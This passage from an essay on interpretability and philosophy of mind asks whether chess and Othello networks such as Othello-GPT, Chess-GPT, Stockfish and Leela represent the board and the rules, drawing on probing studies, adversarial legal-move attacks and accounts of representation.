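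This is consistent with the probes, because a network can represent the whole board and still rely on something else when it learns a new task. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) offers an explanation for both findings. Training directly reinforces information about squares that affect the next move. It reinforces information about other squares only indirectly, through their possible effect on later moves or because the network computes them with the same machinery. The network would therefore learn the whole board, but less firmly where the next move doesn't depend on it.

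### Legal games that force illegal moves

A network with a high legal-move rate can still fail in many games. If each of its moves has a 99.8% chance of being legal, independently of the others, it will make at least one illegal move over 40 moves in about 8% of games (1 − 0.998^40). An opponent can make failures far more common by looking for positions that cause them.

Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, built such opponents for chess. They call a model sound if its chosen move is legal after every possible legal game. Nobody can check every game, but a single illegal move proves that a model isn't sound. They trained 24 models with 86 million parameters each, on human, engine and random games. The models trained on the largest datasets made legal moves 99.75% to 99.98% of the time on ordinary test games.

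In their strongest attack, the opponent plays White and considers each of its legal moves a. For each one, it finds the illegal reply b that the model rates most likely, and it plays the move for which that probability is highest:

choose a to maximise the highest P(b | game so far, a) over all illegal replies b.

The opponent always makes legal moves, though often bad ones. The table shows how often it forced models with ordinary next-move training to make an illegal move, compared with an opponent that plays at random.

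| Training games and opening | Random opponent | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million random games, familiar opening | 67% | 97% |
| 16 million Lichess games, familiar opening | 11% | 39% |
| 16 million Lichess games, 60 random plies first | 50% | 86% |

None of the 24 models was sound. The Lichess model seems much safer mainly because its moves tend to return the game to familiar positions. When games begin with 60 random plies, it fails in most of them against the attack. Its training data match Chess-GPT's in size and source, so a larger set of human games doesn't fully solve the problem that Vafa and colleagues found in Othello.

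Many models also broke down suddenly after about 150 moves, the length of the longest games in their training data. Balogh and Jelasity take this as a sign that the models don't use an abstract board, since a board doesn't get longer as a game goes on. But networks of this type usually learn separate numbers for each place in the sequence, so the models may have failed because the numbers for later places were never trained.

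Balogh and Jelasity also question whether these networks use the board that probes find. One of their attacks chose moves that made the probe's board as inaccurate as possible, but it was often no better than random play at forcing illegal moves. In about 81% of the cases where it did force an illegal move from the Lichess model, the probe's board still showed that the move was illegal. They conclude that in most of the models, the board that the probe reads has no causal role in predicting the next move.

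That conclusion goes further than the evidence, because Balogh and Jelasity probed only the last layer. By that layer, the network may have already used the board to choose its move, so the board information that remains has no further effect. In Chess-GPT, the board was easiest to read at layer 12 of 16, and Karvonen changed the model's moves by editing its middle layers. Repeating those edits on Balogh and Jelasity's models would show whether the models differ from Chess-GPT or the probes were just in the wrong layer.

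### The position and the rules that change it

A network can make an illegal move because it has the position wrong, or because it applies the rules wrongly to the right position. *MetaOthello* (2026) provides a way to separate these causes. It defines a game by a starting position, a validation rule V that gives the legal moves in a position, and an update rule U that gives the new position after a move.

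In the short Othello game above, Black plays C5, and U turns the disc on D5 black. V then gives White three legal moves: C4, C6 and E6. A network that had learned V perfectly but failed to turn over the disc on D5 would predict B5, C4, D3, E6 and F5. Two of these, C4 and E6, are legal anyway, so if the network gave all five moves the same probability, checking one of its moves would miss the mistake 40% of the time.

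The edits to the internal board are mainly evidence about V, because the predicted moves changed to match the edited position, even when that position was impossible. They are weaker evidence about U, because they replace the result of the updates instead of testing how the network makes them. The best evidence about U comes from Nanda and colleagues, who found that Othello-GPT also represents which discs the last move turned over. When they removed this information for one such disc, the predicted moves mostly matched a board on which that disc had kept its old colour. The average number of errors, measured against that board, fell from 1.69 to 0.49.

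Philosophers and other theorists have used Othello-GPT as an example of machine understanding. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) cites its legal play in unfamiliar games, together with the probes, as striking evidence of an internal model of the board. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) goes further, saying that the network learns a hidden model of both the board and the rules. For random Othello games, there is strong support for a model of the board. Whether the network also has a model of the rules depends on whether a large collection of local rules counts as one. These local rules give the right answer in nearly every game, but none of them is a general rule that applies to every line on the board.

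Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) studied the rules more directly in *From States to Dynamics*, dividing illegal Othello moves into three kinds: moves to an occupied square, moves to an empty square that enclose nothing, and moves that would have been legal for the other player. The total probability that Othello-GPT gives to illegal moves stays low for most of the game but reaches 7.1% by move 58. This is compatible with the 0.01% error rate that Li and colleagues reported, because they checked only whether the network's most likely move was legal.

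Cao and colleagues inserted three kinds of illegal moves into games and found that linear probes could distinguish them from legal moves and from each other. A method that used no labels, only the size of the change in the network's activity from one move to the next, worked less well. Given one illegal move and one legal move, it ranked them correctly about 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

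These results don't yet show that the network has a concept of legality. In random games, every legal move is about equally likely and illegal moves never occur, so the illegal moves are nearly the same as the unexpected ones. A network trained on human games could separate the two, because it gives very low probabilities to legal but bad moves. If its activity after an illegal move differed consistently from its activity after a legal move to which it had given the same low probability, it would be responding to legality and not only to how unlikely the move was.

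## What it takes to represent the board or the rules

Researchers who agree on every measurement of a network can still disagree about whether it represents the board, because they mean different things by "represent". Some require only that the network's activity contain the information. Stockfish's network meets this loosest standard before it does any arithmetic, because its input already encodes where the pieces are. Others also require that the network use the information, or that the representation still work in positions unlike any in training, and hardly any network meets the most demanding standard.

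### Information that a probe can recover

One view is that representing something just means carrying information about it, as smoke does about fire and a thermometer does about temperature. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) applies this idea to language models, with Othello-GPT as an example. On this view, a successful probe is enough to show that a network represents what the probe detects.

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, makes the idea precise. The information that the activity h carries about a property Z is

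I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h),

where H(Z) is the uncertainty about Z beforehand and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains once h is known. A probe's average loss L can't be lower than the remaining uncertainty, so the activity carries at least H(Z) − L. Suppose the white queen is under attack in 20% of positions, which makes H(Z) about 0.72 bits. A probe with a loss of 0.22 bits then shows that the activity carries at least half a bit about attacks on the queen.

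This standard is easy to apply, and it can give a firm "no", as it does for castling rights in Stockfish's network.

A positive result from a probe means much less than a negative one. Later layers can't add information, so if we measure knowledge by what a probe can recover, a network has the most knowledge of attacks on the queen at its input, before it has calculated anything. Allowing only simple probes helps with attacks but not with the placement of the pieces, which a linear probe can read directly from the input of Stockfish's network.

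### Using the information and getting it wrong

Harding therefore adds two conditions. The system must use the information to perform its task, and the activity must be able, at least in principle, to misrepresent the property. The second condition matters because people want representations to explain a system's failures as well as its successes.

One experiment on Leela's BT4 network fits this description well. Lin and colleagues made the network treat a square as defended by a rook that didn't defend it, and the network became less likely to give checkmate there, a mistake we can explain in chess terms.

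To test for use, Harding proposes an intervention a that makes probes less certain about the property:

H(g(a(h))) > H(g(h)) for every plausible successful probe g.

If the output gets worse after the information is erased, the system was using it. The erasure has to work against every plausible probe, because nobody knows how the later layers use the activity, and any single probe is only a stand-in for them. BT4 seems to record a bishop's control of a square several times, so erasing one copy could leave the others. Harding suggests preferring linear probes and small ones, but regards the full list of plausible probes as an open problem.

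The intervention also has to leave everything else unchanged, which is hard in chess. It isn't clear how to erase the fact that White has two bishops without also erasing where they stand.

*Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that Harding's criteria are tied to a particular task, which makes the resulting claims less general. Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained a transformer on Othello, but that training didn't make it rely more on the board in new tasks. Harding could say that such a network represents the board for one task and not for another, but that wouldn't help much in predicting what the network will do on a third.

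The same paper drops the requirement that error be possible, on the grounds that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything by itself. For example, a chess network could register a threat correctly and still give it too little weight. The point about explanation is fair, but the possibility of error still distinguishes BT4's feature from smoke, which can't misrepresent fire.

### Holding up in unfamiliar positions

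The best reason to demand a general model is that the rules of chess apply in every position, even one that has never occurred before. A network that correctly represents how a bishop moves only in ordinary games has arguably learned what those games look like rather than the rule.

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) proposes criteria that include accuracy, use, coherence and uniformity. For an internal chessboard, coherence might mean that the board never contains two white kings, and uniformity might mean that it works as well after 60 random plies as in a familiar opening. Karvonen's probes read each square of Chess-GPT's board separately, so their high accuracy doesn't show whether the remaining errors produce impossible boards. Counting the kings on each decoded board would be an easy way to check.

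Almost no system passes if representing the rules requires a fully general model. All 24 of Balogh and Jelasity's chess models made illegal moves under adversarial attack. Hand-written code has errors too. Stockfish 18 fixed a rare problem involving threefold repetition, en passant and pins, according to its announcement, but that problem doesn't mean Stockfish 17 lacked the rules of chess. It makes more sense to ask how strange a position has to be before a system fails, and how often it fails.

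*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, by Pierre Beckmann and Matthieu Queloz, replaces the yes-or-no question with three levels of understanding:

- Conceptual understanding means having one internal feature for the same thing in its different forms.
- State-of-the-world understanding means connecting such features into facts, and in some cases updating them as the world changes.
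- Principled understanding means having a compact mechanism that covers a whole class of cases.

Their main example of principled understanding is a small network trained to add numbers modulo 113, where 55 + 71 = 126 becomes 13. At first it memorised the sums in its training data. After around 10,000 passes through the data, it began to solve the others too. Researchers found that it had learned to treat numbers as angles and add them with formulas such as

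cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b.

Angles wrap around a circle by themselves, so one method handles all 113 × 113 = 12,769 sums.

Beckmann and Queloz place Othello-GPT at the state-of-the-world level. It uses many local rules rather than a compact mechanism. Leela's rook heads, which trace a rook's moves even from squares it hasn't reached, look more like a compact mechanism, but nobody has shown that they cover all of the rook's movement.

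Beckmann and Queloz give three replies to the objection that Othello-GPT understands the board no more than a climate model understands jet streams, which an expert could find in the model's output even if no variable stands for them. A linear probe can read Othello-GPT's internal board, its codes for neighbouring squares lie close together, and editing the internal board changes its moves. They say they haven't tested whether the network uses the grid-like arrangement of the codes.

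Only the reply about editing applies to Stockfish and Leela. Stockfish's developers chose an input that a linear probe can read, and Leela's designers gave each square its own token, so these design choices don't show that either network learned anything.

Beckmann and Queloz discuss a difficulty with the graded account at length. A network is a "motley mix" of good mechanisms and crude shortcuts working in parallel, and the shortcuts sometimes override the good mechanisms. For example, researchers found a circuit for logical form in language models, but it is overridden when the premises of an argument sound absurd. Similarly, in Leela's forgotten puzzles, later layers drop a correct solution. A network may therefore show different levels of understanding in different positions.

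### The queen that comes out early

In his essay "A Cure for the Common Code?", the philosopher Daniel Dennett recalls a programmer's criticism of a rival chess program: "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The description was useful because an opponent could usually count on chasing the queen around the board, but nothing in the program corresponded to that sentence.

*Inexplicit Information* (Cummins, 1986) describes several ways a chess program could come to move its queen early. The simplest would be an instruction to do so. Cummins argues that even then, the program would only execute the instruction, much as a rubber band stretches when someone pulls it. The program does represent the position, because it stores a description of the pieces and consults it later. To count as knowledge, the instruction would also have to be stored, available as a premise in reasoning, and open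 to revision in light of evidence.

The tendency to bring the queen out early could also come from the order in which the program considers its pieces. Cummins imagines a program that starts with the least valuable pieces and turns to more valuable ones only if it finds no good move. If it rates aggressive moves highly, few opening moves will be good enough, and it will get to the queen too soon. In another example, the program has poor tactics for controlling the centre, and good opponents exploit them until only the queen can protect its knights. The queen then comes out early partly because of how the opponents play.

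Another possible cause is that the neural network learned in training to value an active queen highly, without anyone having written a rule about queens. If Stockfish tended to bring its queen out early, one could test this by evaluating, without search, pairs of positions that differ only in whether the queen is still on d1. A consistent preference for the active queen would suggest that the network was the cause. If there were no such preference, one could vary the search depth and then the opponents. The description "it thinks it should get its queen out early" would predict the moves equally well whatever the cause.

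Descriptions of real engines can also leave the source of a behavior unclear. Stockfish may appear to lose confidence as the pieces shuffle, partly because a formula shrinks its score as the fifty-move count rises. Leela's caution about sacrifices is at least partly learned. Calling Stockfish 8 materialistic because of its score in Penrose's position summarizes its behavior well, but doesn't show how much of that behavior came from the evaluation and how much from the search.

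A network may know how knights move without storing the rule anywhere. *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, supports this with another of Dennett's arguments. If a network looked up a stored rule about knights, something would then have to apply the rule. If that required another stored rule, the process would never end, so at some point a mechanism must produce the right squares without looking up a rule. A collection of circuits that does this could be all there is to knowing how a knight moves, so the lack of a "knights move like this" feature would be weak evidence that the network hasn't learned the rule.

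Cummins would describe this as information in the system, but not knowledge. The disagreement is partly about words, but it affects what researchers should look for. Those who expect a stored rule will search for a single feature, while those who expect a mechanism will test whether the network finds the right squares for a knight anywhere on the board.

### Does the engine as a whole understand chess?

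In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle imagines being locked in a room with Chinese symbols and instructions for manipulating them. By following the instructions, Searle answers questions in Chinese correctly without understanding a word. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes a forerunner, the "paper machine" that Alan Turing wrote about in 1948. It is a chess program that a person carries out by hand without needing to know how to play.

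The best-known reply to Searle's Chinese room argument is that the person in the room is only one part of a system, and the understanding belongs to the whole. Stockfish fits this reply well because the engine handles castling rights and checks, although its network deals with neither. On this view, asking whether the network understands chess is like asking whether the person in the room understands Chinese.

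The LessWrong essay argues that if AlphaZero prefers one move to another because of a very deep search, the reasons may exist only at the level of the whole system. Stockfish's search returns a principal variation, the best line of play it found for both sides, which shows some of the reasons for its choice. But the reasons for rejecting the other moves are spread over millions of positions in branches that the engine is no longer searching.

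Searle answered that a person could memorise all the instructions and carry them out mentally. The person would then be the whole system and still wouldn't understand Chinese. This is less convincing for chess. Someone who ran Stockfish's program mentally at full speed would find every legal move, foresee checkmates and beat every grandmaster, and it is hard to say what else understanding chess would require. Searle could reply that if the program consisted only of numbers, the person might not realise they were playing a game.

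Other critics want the symbols connected to the outside world, for instance by putting the computer inside a robot. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument*, Searle thinks his thought experiment still works with the room inside the robot. The connection matters less in chess, because symbols can describe a position completely.

The whole-engine view is reasonable, but it doesn't show what the network has learned. The engine would play legally and find short checkmates even if the network's evaluations were random. If that counts as understanding the rules, the engine would understand them whatever the network contained.

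### Four systems compared

The table shows where each kind of information comes from. "Supplied" means the network receives it as input, and "enforced by code" means hand-written code works it out. "Used" means the output clearly depends on the information, either because of how the system is built or because an intervention changed the output. The Stockfish columns describe version 19.

| | Stockfish's network | Stockfish engine | Leela's network | Chess-GPT |
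|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piece placement | Supplied, used | Enforced by code, used | Supplied, used | Learned, used |
| How pieces move | Partly supplied | Enforced by code, used | Learned, used | Learned |
| Legality | Absent | Enforced by code, used | Untested | Learned, with gaps |
| Threats | Supplied | Enforced by code, used | Learned, used | Untested |
| Future moves | Untested | Enforced by code, used | Learned, used in some puzzles | Untested |

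Only the engine comes close to meeting the strictest standard, because its code applies the same rules in every position, apart from occasional bugs.

"Partly supplied" in the first column refers to the threat inputs. These leave out moves to empty squares, according to the definition in the developers' note on Next Chess Move. They also don't show which captures are legal, because a bishop pinned to its king still attacks pieces that it may not take. No one has tested whether the network has learned more about movement than these inputs supply.

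Stockfish's network does not represent which moves are legal, because its input omits some of the facts that determine legality and it has no output for individual moves. The engine's code handles both legality and impossible positions. If someone enters an impossible position, Stockfish 19 prints an error message and shuts down.

For versions before Stockfish 18, the entry for threats would be "learned" at best, based on the evidence about the fork in *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent*. The cell doesn't include "used" because the matches didn't isolate the threat inputs. Switching off one threat input at a time and recording the change in the evaluation would quickly settle whether the network uses them.

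The information supplied to the network can also be wrong. In April 2026 a developer reported in a note on Next Chess Move that a capturing promotion could leave an invalid threat feature switched on, and that this bug had existed since the developers introduced threat inputs. The network would then evaluate a position partly on a threat that wasn't there. The mistake was in the code that supplied the input, though the result looks like Harding's misrepresentation. If the leftover feature was one of the impossible pawn threats, its weights were random, so it would have added noise to the evaluation instead of a false threat.

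The evidence on movement and threats in Leela's network comes from Lin and colleagues' features and from Jenner and colleagues' experiments, which cut the links of individual attention heads. Legality is untested because Leela's code removes illegal moves before anyone sees the result. The evidence in the cell for future moves comes mainly from Jenner and colleagues' puzzles, most of which have nearly forced solutions. *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024) compares pairs of game trajectories to look for features linked to a chess agent's plans, but its analysis is mostly qualitative, so it adds little evidence that a network uses such features.

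The most disputed cell is probably the one for legality in Chess-GPT. Karvonen's edits are good evidence that the model uses a representation of the board and has learned how the pieces move, though nobody has isolated the mechanism. But Balogh and Jelasity's strongest attack often made a similar model play illegal moves, especially after random openings. Nobody has tried this attack on Chess-GPT. If it did about as badly, it would still meet Harding's standard for representing the board, but it wouldn't have a general model of the rules.
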